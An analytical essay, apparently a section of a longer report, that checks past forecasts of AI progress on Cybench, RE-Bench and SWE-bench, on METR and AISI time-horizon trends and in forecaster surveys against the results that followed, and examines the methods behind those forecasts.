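Here t is the release date, z the chatbot rating and y the benchmark score. The team fitted the first equation only to frontier models, those that no earlier model had beaten. They fitted the second to all models, assuming that ability and score are related in the same way for strong and weak models.

Substituting the first equation into the second gives y = σ(e·c·t + constant). The forecast log-odds therefore rise by the same amount every month, which doesn't allow progress to speed up. A forecast made directly from release date has the same form, so using the ratings changes only the data that determine the slope and starting level.

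To test the methods, the team sorted 38 models with scores on six written benchmarks into four groups by release date. They fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. The table gives the root-mean-square error for frontier models, on a scale where 1 is a perfect benchmark score.

| Route to the score | From training compute | From release date |
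|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Through chatbot rating | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| Through PC-1 | 0.105 | 0.082 |

The best method used release date to predict PC-1, and PC-1 to predict the benchmark score. But calculating PC-1 requires every model's score on the same set of benchmarks, and many leading models lacked those scores. Most leading developers had also stopped publishing their training compute. The team therefore used the second-best method, which relied on release dates and chatbot ratings. These were available for almost every model, and the method's typical error was about 9.5 percentage points.

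That error is a poor guide to how accurate the forecasts would be. Some of the test periods were only two months long, while the real forecast was for 11 months ahead. All 38 models were open, and the strongest was rated 1259, while OpenAI's o1 had already reached 1335. None of the six benchmarks tested agents. Some of the data also look wrong. For example, Qwen2.5-72B scores 1% on a set of hard mathematics problems, although its predecessor scores 38%.

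### The forecasts and the outcomes

For the agent tests, the team ran 17 models on Cybench and SWE-bench Verified with deliberately simple software. Each model had a command line, a Python tool and a file editor, and could use up to 50 messages and 2 million tokens. The team based its low-elicitation forecasts on these results. For the high-elicitation forecasts, it added the best public results, which often came from more elaborate software. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with the team's agent and 62.2% with the best public one.

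METR supplied RE-Bench scores for eight models but had put little effort into elicitation, so the benchmark has only a low-elicitation forecast. The team set the curve's upper limit at 1.67, an estimate of the highest achievable average score.

The outcomes below come from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

| Test | Elicitation | Forecast for January 2026 | Best score at end of 2025 | Error |
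|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Low | 55% | 82% | −27 points |
| Cybench | High | 66% | 82% | −16 points |
| RE-Bench | Low | 0.73 | 1.13, on five of seven tasks | −0.40 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Low | 54% | 80.9% | −27 points |
| SWE-bench Verified | High | 87% | 80.9% | +6 points |

Since the outcomes are the best published scores, the high-elicitation forecasts are the natural ones to judge where they exist.

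Pimpale and colleagues also forecast when models would score 90% on Cybench and SWE-bench, and 1 on RE-Bench. They chose 90% as an arbitrary sign of strong performance, and 1 because it is the expert baseline.

| Score | Central forecast | 95% interval | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on Cybench, high elicitation | December 2026 | April 2026 to April 2029 | February 2026 |
| 1 on RE-Bench | December 2026 | August 2025 to May 2033 | By November 2025, on five tasks |
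| 90% on SWE-bench Verified, high elicitation | March 2026 | October 2025 to September 2027 | Not reached by the end of 2025 |

Scores on Cybench passed 90% before the forecast interval began. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 solved an average of 93% of tasks on a single attempt, and declared the benchmark saturated. The score covered 37 of the 40 tasks, so Opus 4.6 was only about one task above 90%. But the model's later, corrected score of 100% makes it unlikely that it passed 90% by chance.

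RE-Bench scores reached the threshold about 13 months before the forecast's central date but within its interval. Falling within the interval is only weak evidence that the forecast was good, because an interval of nearly eight years would have covered almost any plausible outcome.

The team calculated these intervals by refitting the curves to 10,000 random resamples of the data. The intervals therefore reflect how much the forecast depends on which models were in the sample. They don't account for a change in the trend itself, because every resample comes from the same period and every fitted curve has the same shape. This made the Cybench interval too narrow as a range of possible outcomes.

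### How many months the forecasts missed by

For Cybench, the high-elicitation forecast was 66% in January 2026 and 90% in December, 11 months later. In log-odds, those scores are:

ln(0.66 / 0.34) = 0.66

ln(0.90 / 0.10) = 2.20

The forecast therefore implies a rise in log-odds of about 0.14 a month. The actual score of 82% has log-odds of 1.52, which is 0.86 above the forecast. A rise of 0.86 would take about six months at the forecast rate, so the Cybench score reached 82% about six months earlier than forecast.

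This estimate depends on which of Claude Opus 4.5's scores we use. Besides the 82% and the later 89%, Anthropic gave the model 79% on the 37 tasks used for Opus 4.6. The forecast is about five months slow if we use 79% and about ten months slow if we use 89%. The monthly rate is also approximate, because the January score comes from one fit to all the data, while the December date is the median of the 10,000 refits.

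The gap had widened by February. The same curve gives 69% for that month, but Opus 4.6 scored 93%, about 13 months ahead of the curve.

On RE-Bench, the same calculation with a maximum of 1.67 implies a rise of about 0.06 a month and puts the score of 1.13 about 17 months ahead of the forecast. Differences in testing inflate this lead. According to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Gemini 3 Pro had 16 two-hour attempts at each task, and Google counted the best result on all but one task. Google left out two tasks that require internet access.

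The forecast was based on less generous scoring, which gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.51. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that the same model reached 0.61 when testers kept the best of 128 half-hour attempts. That difference equals four or five months on the forecast curve. Subtracting it leaves the forecast off by about a year, though the two missing tasks could make the error larger or smaller.

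A fairer comparison uses OpenAI's o1-preview, which scored 0.60 at the end of 2024 with the same budget of 16 two-hour attempts, though with different software and on all seven tasks. Even after this generous correction for how the models were tested, RE-Bench scores rose from 0.60 to 1.13 in a year, nearly twice the forecast pace. Google still judged the result substantially below the level at which it would suspect that a model could automate AI research.

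The SWE-bench forecast, by contrast, was too high. Its high-elicitation curve rises by about 0.15 a month, which puts the 80.9% score about three months behind it. The curve's two published points are only two months apart, so rounding alone could put the true lag anywhere from two to four months. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* reports a similar miss by *AI 2027*, a scenario that predicted 85% by mid-2025, when the best score was 74.5%.

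### Reasoning models and the starting point

Pimpale and colleagues gave several reasons in advance why their forecasts might be wrong. Most of their data came from models that developers had improved mainly by training them on more text with more computing power. In late 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. If this approach sped up progress, forecasts based on the old trend would be too low. Some of the team thought the estimates were too conservative for this reason, according to *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, a summary by Apollo Research, the AI safety group that supervised the work.

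The results on Cybench and RE-Bench fit that explanation, but the result on SWE-bench does not. Software problems also suit reasoning models, so faster progress in reasoning should have pushed the SWE-bench score above its forecast too.

The Cybench forecast's curve also started too low. Extending the high-elicitation curve back to January 2025 gives 27%, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet had already scored 35%. Binksmith and colleagues, who ran a survey of forecasts for 2025, later learned that the US AI Safety Institute had measured o1 at 45%. The curve was therefore about six months behind at the start of the forecast year.

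From 45% at the start of 2025 to 82% at the end, the log-odds rose by 0.14 a month, the same pace the forecast implied. On these figures, the forecast was right about the speed of progress in 2025 but wrong about the level. If we start from Claude's 35% instead, progress was about a quarter faster than forecast, and the low starting point explains nearly half of the six-month miss.

The high-elicitation curve began so low partly because the team fitted it to all the results together, including those from their own simple agent. That agent solved only 20% of Cybench with the same Claude model that scored 35% elsewhere. The forecast was meant to predict the best results, but a curve fitted to both weak and strong results for the same models will sit below the best ones. The team's own Cybench results also include o1-mini, at 15%, but not o1.

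In this account, reasoning models partly explain the miss, because o1 scored 45% and the curve failed to match that. But the forecast would have been much better if the team had started the curve from the highest score available, even without a theory of how reasoning would change the trend.

Progress then sped up. On the same 37 tasks, the log-odds rose by about 1.3 between Opus 4.5 in November and Opus 4.6 in February, or more than 0.4 a month, about three times the forecast rate. This is only one comparison between two models, and it is close to the top of the scale. Still, even a curve that started in the right place in January 2025 would have been rising too slowly by February 2026.

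### Elicitation

The team also warned that they had put little effort into elicitation. Anthropic's setup for testing Opus 4.5 on Cybench was close to the simple agent behind the low-elicitation forecast of 55%. According to Anthropic's system card, the model had a code editor and a terminal on a machine with standard hacking tools, and its 82% score is an average over single attempts. The low-elicitation forecast therefore missed by 27 points, or about 11 months.

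So beating the forecast did not require better software around the model or repeated attempts. Similarly, Anthropic found that an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was more likely to solve a Cybench task in one attempt than Claude Opus 4.1 was with repeated attempts. Most of the improvement seems to have come from the models themselves, although reasoning models use more text per attempt, so a larger token budget may account for part of it.

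Elicitation explains more on the other two tests. On RE-Bench, changing only the number of attempts raised one model's score from 0.51 to 0.61. On SWE-bench, elicitation accounts for the whole 33-point gap between the two forecasts, and the actual score was much closer to the higher one. The low-elicitation forecast reached 90% in January 2028, nearly two years later than the high-elicitation forecast.

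### Too few models, and one measure of ability

The third warning was that the sample is small, because only a few models are ever at the frontier. In this data, the problem is worst in the first equation, which predicts ratings from release dates. Every model in the agent data has a release date of November 2023 or later except one version of GPT-3.5, so that model strongly affects the slope of the fitted line.

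The forecast also relies on questionable model dates. The team tested OpenAI's January 2024 version of GPT-3.5 but dated it March 2022, and dated an April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo to November 2023. There is a case for dating a model by its first version, but the ratings are for the later versions. The earlier dates spread the same gain in ratings over a longer period, which makes progress look slower and may have made the forecast too cautious.

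Later ratings suggest that the line was indeed too shallow. In the team's data, the top rating rises from 1106 to 1335 in 33 months, or about 7 points a month. At that rate it would have reached about 1410 in November 2025. Google's *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* reports a rating of 1501 for Gemini 3 Pro that month, about a year ahead of the line. This check is rough because ratings are relative to the other models in the comparison, and those had changed.

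If the models really were a year ahead in general ability, the second equation would give about 91% on Cybench, 1.0 on RE-Bench and more than 95% on SWE-bench. The RE-Bench forecast would have been much closer to the actual 1.13, and the Cybench forecast would have changed from 16 points too low to 9 points too high. The SWE-bench forecast, already too high, would have become considerably worse. A single measure of ability moves all three forecasts in the same direction, so it can't correct two that were too low and one that was too high. Owen had found the same difficulty with individual tasks, and it limits how much a better forecast of general ability could have helped.

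SWE-bench may also have a lower maximum score than the 100% the team assumed when fitting its curve. Epoch AI estimates that 5% to 10% of the benchmark's problems are flawed. If no model can solve those, the maximum is 90% to 95%, and scaling the forecast down in proportion gives 78% to 83%, a range that includes the actual score. Refitting the curve with the lower maximum would also change its slope and would probably correct less of the error.

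Epoch AI doubted that flawed problems alone had kept scores near 80%, because the many models it had tested had collectively solved 87% of the problems. But the forecast was also 87%, so to meet it a single model would have had to solve as many problems as all of those models combined.

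## Forecasts from trends in task length

Benchmark scores can't exceed 100%, so they leave less to forecast as models improve. The length of task a model can complete, called its time horizon, has no such limit, and for several years it rose steadily enough to extrapolate. In March 2025 METR reported that the best models' time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By April 2026 the best models were about six months ahead of a projection at that rate. Projections from AISI's hacking trends were too slow by more than a year, although AISI never offered them as forecasts.

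### From human times to a time horizon

METR introduced the 50% time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR first measures how long each task takes a person by paying professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to attempt it, then taking the geometric mean of the successful times. Successful attempts of one hour and four hours, for example, give a task length of two hours. If METR has no usable human times, often because too few people succeeded, it uses an expert's estimate. Estimates account for 29% of the 228 tasks, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026).

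The model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. This is the same S-shape that Pimpale and colleagues used for benchmark scores, turned around so that success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. METR writes the chance of success on a task of length t as:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Each model has its own h and β. METR chooses the values that make the observed successes and failures most likely, and gives less weight to each task that belongs to a large family of similar ones. When t equals h, the chance of success is exactly 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The steepness β determines how quickly success falls away on longer tasks. The horizon for any other success rate p follows from the same curve:

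H(p) = h · (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

The 80% horizon is h · (1/4)^(1/β), where h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, so its β is about 0.6. The curve then gives it a 98% chance of success on a one-minute task and 37% on a 30-hour task.

A 12-hour horizon refers to how long the task takes a person, and the model usually finishes much sooner. The model's chance of success also varies among 12-hour tasks, rather than being even on each one. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, a range that included its estimated horizon at the time. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

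To find the doubling time, METR takes the models that set a record when they came out, plots the logarithm of their horizons against their release dates, and fits a straight line. The projection is then:

H(t) = H(t₀) · 2^((t − t₀)/D)

Here H(t₀) is the horizon at the start and D is the doubling time. A five-hour horizon that doubles every seven months becomes 20 hours after 14 months. METR also tried a straight-line trend and a hyperbola on models released up to March 2025, but the exponential fitted much better.

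### How much history to use

METR's seven-month estimate of the doubling time is more precisely 196 days, with a confidence interval from 162 to 223. After enlarging its task suite in January 2026, METR also recalculated the trend over shorter periods. The horizon doubled every 131 days for models released since 2023, compared with 165 days on the old tasks. For models released since 2024, it doubled every 89 days, compared with 109 before.

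Forecasters therefore had to decide how far back to look. The table shows Claude Opus 4.5's 320-minute horizon, from late November 2025, projected forward at each of the three new rates. The last row gives the later results for Opus 4.6 in February and Claude Mythos Preview in April.

| Doubling time | Models used | Early February 2026 | Early April 2026 | End of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days | Since 2019 | 7 hours | 9 hours | 22 hours |
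| 131 days | Since 2023 | 8 hours | 11 hours | 45 hours |
| 89 days | Since 2024 | 9 hours | 15 hours | About 120 hours |
| METR's estimate | — | 12 hours | 16 hours or more | — |

The doubling time estimated from the longest record, 196 days, gave the worst forecast. It implied that models would reach task lengths of 16 hours around the start of October, six months after Anthropic published Mythos Preview's system card. The forecast from the 131-day doubling time was about two and a half months late, and the one from the 89-day doubling time was about a week late. Anthropic's staff were already using the model in February, and counting from then makes each forecast six weeks later still.

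The 89-day rate may have come so close partly by luck. Every projection in the table starts from Opus 4.5 alone, and METR's estimate for that model had a wide confidence interval. The 16-hour figure is also at the limit of what METR's suite can reliably measure, so the true horizon could have been much longer.

Before 2026 it was reasonable to doubt that the faster rate would last. In November 2025 METR estimated the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours 42 minutes and judged it to be on trend. After the January revision, the essay *METR Time Horizons* put recent growth at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It forecast that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful attempts) took up a sizable share of computing budgets. The results for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview showed no sign of a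 slowdown.

### Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026

Ajeya Cotra made the clearest dated forecast of this kind on January 14, 2026, on the blog Planned Obsolescence. She predicted the longest 50% horizon that METR would report by December 31. Her median was 24 hours and her 20th percentile was 15 hours. Her 80th percentile was a horizon too long for METR to bound accurately, but "probably around 40 hours" in reality.

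Cotra started from Opus 4.5's horizon on the old suite, 4 hours 49 minutes. The long-run trend implied slightly less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, and she raised that to 24 because the recent pace might have been faster. She had some reason to be cautious, because when she reviewed her forecasts for 2025, she found that she had overestimated progress on almost every benchmark.

Cotra's forecast should have given more weight to the recent pace. On the old suite, the horizon had doubled every 109 days since 2024, and that rate gives about 62 hours by the end of 2026, three times the projection from the long-run trend. Her median was close to the long-run projection, and her 80th percentile was well below 62 hours. METR published the 109-day figure only after she wrote, but most of the data behind it was already public.

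Anthropic released Opus 4.6 three weeks after the forecast. If the horizon had risen steadily from Opus 4.5's 5 hours 20 minutes to the 24 hours Cotra predicted, it would have reached 12 hours in late June. Opus 4.6 reached that level between four and five months earlier. On the same path, models would have reached 16 hours in mid-September, at least five months after Mythos Preview did.

Cotra revised her forecast in early March, in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*. She now guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it. METR's data included 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least once and four reliably. AI agents had also built a web browser and a compiler, which would take a person weeks or months, although people had specified both projects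 very precisely and the results were imperfect.

In the revision, Cotra mainly moved from the long-run trend to the recent one. Going from 12 hours in February to 100 hours at the end of December takes about three doublings, or one every 107 days. That is slower than the 89-day rate, so the revision did not require progress to speed up further.

Cotra also suggested a reason horizons might start to rise much faster. A team can divide a year-long project into smaller jobs more easily than it can split up the debugging of one program. If AI agents could divide long projects this way, a model that reliably handled 80-hour tasks might be able to make progress on projects of any length. She doubted that this would fully work, because dividing up a six-month project well might itself be a two-month task.

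The January forecast doesn't resolve until December 31, and its wording makes it hard to score. METR's suite reached its limit in May, so the horizon became too long to bound accurately, as Cotra's 80th percentile described, but at about 16 hours rather than 40. On the old suite, final horizons of 20 and 60 hours would be hard to tell apart, even though 20 is below her median and 60 is far above it.

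METR's November measurements, by Kinniment and colleagues, showed time horizons still growing exponentially on tasks that a program can check. Newsroom America reports that horizons on METR's earlier chart doubled every four months. If they kept doubling at that pace from Opus 4.6's 12 hours, they would reach about 78 hours by the end of the year, more than three times Cotra's January median but below her revised guess.

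In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam reports a lower, indirect estimate by Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organization 80,000 Hours. Todd used Anthropic's internal index of model ability to estimate that the strongest available models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Both figures are above the January median of 24 hours, so that median was probably too low. Todd's estimate falls inside Cotra's range of 15 to 40 hours, while the other figure is above it. METR's November suite also contains different kinds of tasks. Cotra had expected METR to need new ones and chose not to adjust her forecast for the change.

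### AISI's hacking trend

AISI calculates horizons for hacking in much the same way, but focuses on 80% success and limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens. In November 2025 AISI estimated a doubling time of eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, measured from the first reasoning models in late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed far better than either trend implied.

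AISI had said that its curve was not a prediction, so the errors below belong to a hypothetical planner who used the curve as one. The planner starts from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released at the end of September 2025. AISI estimated that the model would succeed 80% of the time on hacking tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. Early April 2026 was about 6.25 months later:

- With an eight-month doubling time: 16 · 2^(6.25/8) ≈ 28 minutes
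- With a 4.7-month doubling time: 16 · 2^(6.25/4.7) ≈ 40 minutes

Mythos Preview solved every task in the suite that would take an expert eight hours or more, on every attempt. Using the faster trend, the planner would have expected an eight-hour horizon in about September 2027, about 17 months too late. Using the slower trend, the planner would have expected it in January 2029, about 33 months too late.

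Sonnet 4.5 may be above or below AISI's fitted line. Even if the line was at 48 minutes in September 2025, three times Sonnet 4.5's horizon, the faster projection would still reach eight hours about nine months late. To reach it on time, the projection would have had to start at about 190 minutes, or 12 times Sonnet 4.5's horizon. Starting from Sonnet 4.5 could therefore account for part of the miss, but probably not most of it.

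AISI's suite has only six tasks of eight hours or more, which adds more doubt. A model that could solve 80% of all tasks that long would still have about a 26% chance of solving all six, and one that could solve 61% would have about a 5% chance. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon could therefore be somewhat below eight hours, but its perfect results are very hard to reconcile with a horizon of 28 or 40 minutes.

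AISI's revision of the doubling time from 8 months to 4.7 was large, but it raised the April projection by only 12 minutes because the period was so short. AISI had also checked whether the February result depended on any single model. Leaving one out moved the doubling time only between 4.1 and 5.0 months, and even 4.1 months gives a projection of just 46 minutes. The check tested how well the trend line described past models, so it could not rule out a new model far above the line.

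Mythos Preview had much less effect on the software trend. AISI calculated the doubling time for METR's 80% horizons since late 2024 as 4.2 months without Mythos Preview and 4.0 months with it. AISI left open whether the larger jump in hacking was the start of a faster trend.

### Why estimates become unreliable near the limit

Opus 4.6 failed so few of METR's long tasks that the 95% interval for its time horizon runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. At a doubling time of 131 days, that range covers about 16 months of progress. David Rein of METR warned, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it" (quoted in Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). Lee concluded that the apparent acceleration in early 2026 might be real or a statistical artifact.

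The choice of curve affects a model's estimated horizon more when the model has failed few long tasks. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its fitting method, a penalty that had made every curve slightly too shallow. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% but had less effect on older ones. METR then tried several other reasonable curves on Opus 4.6, and the model's 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5.

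A model's estimated 50% time horizon can fall when its results improve. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very short tasks, so METR tested the effect of changing the data to make it succeed on every task under 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to more than two hours. The failures on easy tasks had flattened the fitted logistic curve. Removing them made the curve steeper, so it crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

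The human times are uncertain too, because METR relied on estimates for most of the long tasks. It found that 80% of expert estimates fall within a factor of about four of the true length. The longest recorded times are especially likely to be overestimates, because some tasks may be in that group only because their times were estimated too high. METR's rough correction for this noise lowered Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours 38 minutes, but METR could not rule out any reduction between zero and 60%.

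A few tasks can also greatly change a model's estimated horizon. About 15% of METR's suite is public, including five tasks from RE-Bench. When METR left out the public tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, while most other models' horizons changed by only 5% to 10%. Almost all of the drop came from removing the RE-Bench tasks, on which Opus 4.6 had improved sharply over Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR thought the scores were legitimate.

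That lower figure, from the private tasks alone, puts Opus 4.6 almost exactly on the path of Cotra's original forecast. A steady rise from Opus 4.5's time horizon to 24 hours would have passed through about seven hours when Opus 4.6 came out in February. METR's main estimate put the model several months ahead of that path, but the evidence that the forecast was too low became strong only with later models.

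In *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?*, Donahue (2026) tried to predict Mythos Preview's horizon before METR tested it by comparing combined benchmark scores with METR's horizons for 19 earlier models. The relationship was very close for the 14 reasoning models (R² = 0.977, where 1 is a perfect fit) and implied a horizon of about 16 hours. That agrees with the 16 hours Marcus gives for METR's chart in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*. But METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable, so the agreement is weak evidence. A model with a true horizon of 30 hours might have seemed to match the prediction just as well.

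Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of claims about AI, objected that Mythos Preview had exhausted METR's suite only at 50% success, and that plenty of room remained at 80%, which is closer to what most users need. He was right that the 80% horizon was much shorter. Naam puts it at four hours for Mythos Preview. But it had been about 70 minutes for Opus 4.6 two months earlier, so the remaining room was shrinking quickly. The 80% figure also depends on the choice of fitted curve, and METR found that reasonable alternatives could as much as double it for recent models.

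More long tasks would help with most of these problems, but they are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars. Suitable tasks are also hard to find. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because many people could work on them at once. If Cotra is right that longer projects are easier to divide, fewer of them will qualify as the required length grows.

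### Errors in the slope and errors in the ruler

A forecast of time horizons can be wrong because it assumes the wrong doubling time or because it uses a flawed method to convert a model's results into hours.

An error in the estimated doubling time makes a forecast less accurate the further ahead it looks. If a forecaster assumes a doubling time of seven months when the true figure is four, the forecast will be too low by a factor of 1.7 after seven months and 2.8 after 14. An error in the human task times that affects every model equally stays constant. If every human time were twice as long as it should be, all horizons would be doubled but the doubling time would stay the same, so a forecast based on the same human times could still be perfectly accurate. The error would matter only when someone compared the forecast with a different test or with real work.

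*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much uncertainty in the human completion times affects the time horizons and their doubling time. It accounted for failed human attempts, small numbers of attempts and estimated times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons were much less certain. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a consistent error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people could change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

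A factor of 2.3 is about 1.2 doublings, or five months of progress at METR's 131-day rate. That would not be nearly enough to explain how far the hacking forecast fell short. The faster projection was 40 minutes when Mythos Preview was solving tasks of eight hours or more, at least 12 times as long. AISI's human times could have larger errors than METR's, but a constant error would have affected Sonnet 4.5 as well.

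Errors in measuring models' time horizons are harder to separate from errors in estimating the growth rate when the measurement errors affect some models more than others. When METR switched to a new task suite, its time-horizon estimate for the original GPT-4 (March 2023) fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, while its estimate for GPT-5 (August 2025) rose from 138 minutes to 214. This shortened the estimated doubling time between the two models from 6.2 months to 4.9, although the models had not changed. A forecaster who adopted the new rate would be right to expect higher results on the new suite, but wrong to conclude that AI progress had sped up by that amount.

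ErnestScribbler identified one bias of this kind that he could not test. If METR gave harder tasks to stronger professionals, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short compared with those for easier tasks. Models' recent gains would then look smaller than they were, and the true doubling time would be shorter than estimated.

Nguyen and Fithian refitted METR's data without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They found that between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for models. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

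This could make progress in 2023 and 2024 look faster than it was, because the best models were crossing the easy stretch. It can't explain the speed of later progress, because OpenAI's o3 already had a horizon of 121 minutes in April 2025, well above that stretch. The horizon then doubled 2.6 times in less than ten months to reach Opus 4.6's 12 hours, or once every 3.8 months. Opus 4.6's wide interval makes this rate uncertain, but it is still much faster than one doubling every seven months. Nguyen and Fithian did not dispute that growth had been exponential.

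AISI's token limit may affect the slope of its trend as well as the task lengths it measures. Recent models gain more than older ones from a larger token budget, so a fixed limit lowers their scores more. With a higher limit, the measured trend would probably have been steeper, if AISI had had enough difficult tasks to measure it.

Forecasts of real work, by contrast, have been too high. Naam compared horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with data from inside two AI companies. He extrapolated using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined benchmark score on which about five points had corresponded to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon, the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time. He put the real 80% horizons at about 16 minutes for OpenAI's own work and nine minutes for Google's. The extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. *AI 2027*, a scenario whose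 SWE-bench forecast was also too high, overestimated the length of real tasks AI could complete by more than a factor of 100.

Much of that gap comes from how METR measures task length. METR times people who are new to a task, and Naam notes that a specialist in the field might be up to ten times faster. After correcting for the full factor of ten, the extrapolation would still be about three times too high for OpenAI and four times too high for Google. Real assignments are also less clearly defined than METR's tasks. Naam had already raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests, but that adjustment is uncertain.

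Naam argues that the slope is wrong too, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend implies. But four months is a short period, and the result depends on the chosen success rate. From March to October, the success rate of OpenAI's agents on tasks of two to four hours doubled. The 80% horizon barely reflects that improvement, because it depends mostly on how often agents still fail at much shorter tasks.

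## Surveys and tournaments on cyber and autonomy

Every extrapolation so far has depended on someone choosing a starting score, a period of history and a curve. Participants in surveys and tournaments make those choices themselves, and can also consider information that no curve includes, such as a company's plans or recent announcements. Even so, the median forecast in the AI Digest survey for the best end-of-2025 score on Cybench, a hacking benchmark, was 62%, which was 20 points too low. The same participants were much more accurate on machine-learning engineering, and they overestimated progress on ordinary programming.

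### The 2022 tournament

Forecasters had already underestimated AI progress in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 people took part between June and October 2022. Some were superforecasters, and others were specialists in fields such as AI, climate change and nuclear weapons.

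The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group assigned to four AI results that later occurred.

| Test | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
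| Gold-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

All four results depended on the same advances in language models, so they are closer to one large miss than to four separate ones. Both groups overestimated progress in green technology, so general caution about technology does not explain the miss. For example, the superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

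Across all 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate. Neither group's individual forecasts beat a simple algorithm that extended the current trend. The median of all forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, but did not clearly beat the algorithm either. This result supports extrapolating trends in AI less than it seems to, because many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen.

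### The AI Digest survey

Two years later, Binksmith and colleagues asked about hacking and AI research directly. They ran their survey through AI Digest, a website that explains developments in AI, from November 30, 2024 to January 20, 2025. After filtering the data, they had 421 respondents, who did not have to answer every question.

The organizers found respondents mainly through social media and a newsletter. Epoch AI reports that 73% had some professional or academic experience in AI, and four fifths of those had five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that these machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Epoch AI thought the group probably expected faster near-term progress than almost anyone else, which makes the respondents' low forecast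 for hacking more surprising.

The table shows the median forecasts for the end of 2025. OSWorld tests AI models on simple desktop computer tasks, and FrontierMath tests them on very hard mathematics problems. The last column gives the share of respondents' 80% ranges that contained the outcome.

| Test | Best score given as the starting point | Median forecast | Outcome | Error | 80% ranges containing the outcome |
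|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | −20 points | 70% |
| RE-Bench | About 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13, on five of seven tasks | −0.03 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55%, later 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | +7 points | 87% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | −13 points | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% | −1 point | 77% |

Epoch AI first recorded the OSWorld outcome as 66.3%, so the coverage figure in that row may refer to the lower score. Across the other four tests, coverage averages exactly 80%, the intended rate. On Cybench, 91 of the 130 people who gave a valid range included the true score of 82%, even though most respondents' central forecasts were much lower. A planner who looked at the ranges as well as the median would have had some warning.

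The FrontierMath forecast was less accurate than it looks. In December 2024, while the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3 and reported that it had raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was about 30 points too low among people who answered before the announcement and about 10 points too high among those who answered afterwards. The combined median was almost exactly right because these errors nearly cancelled.

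The RE-Bench forecast may also have been accurate partly by luck. Respondents had to predict the best average over all seven tasks, not just the five that Google ran. Epoch AI thought Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have beaten Gemini 3 Pro if anyone had tested them. Some respondents predicted scores above 1.82, the average of the estimated maximum scores on the seven tasks. Epoch AI suspected they had not considered the maximum.

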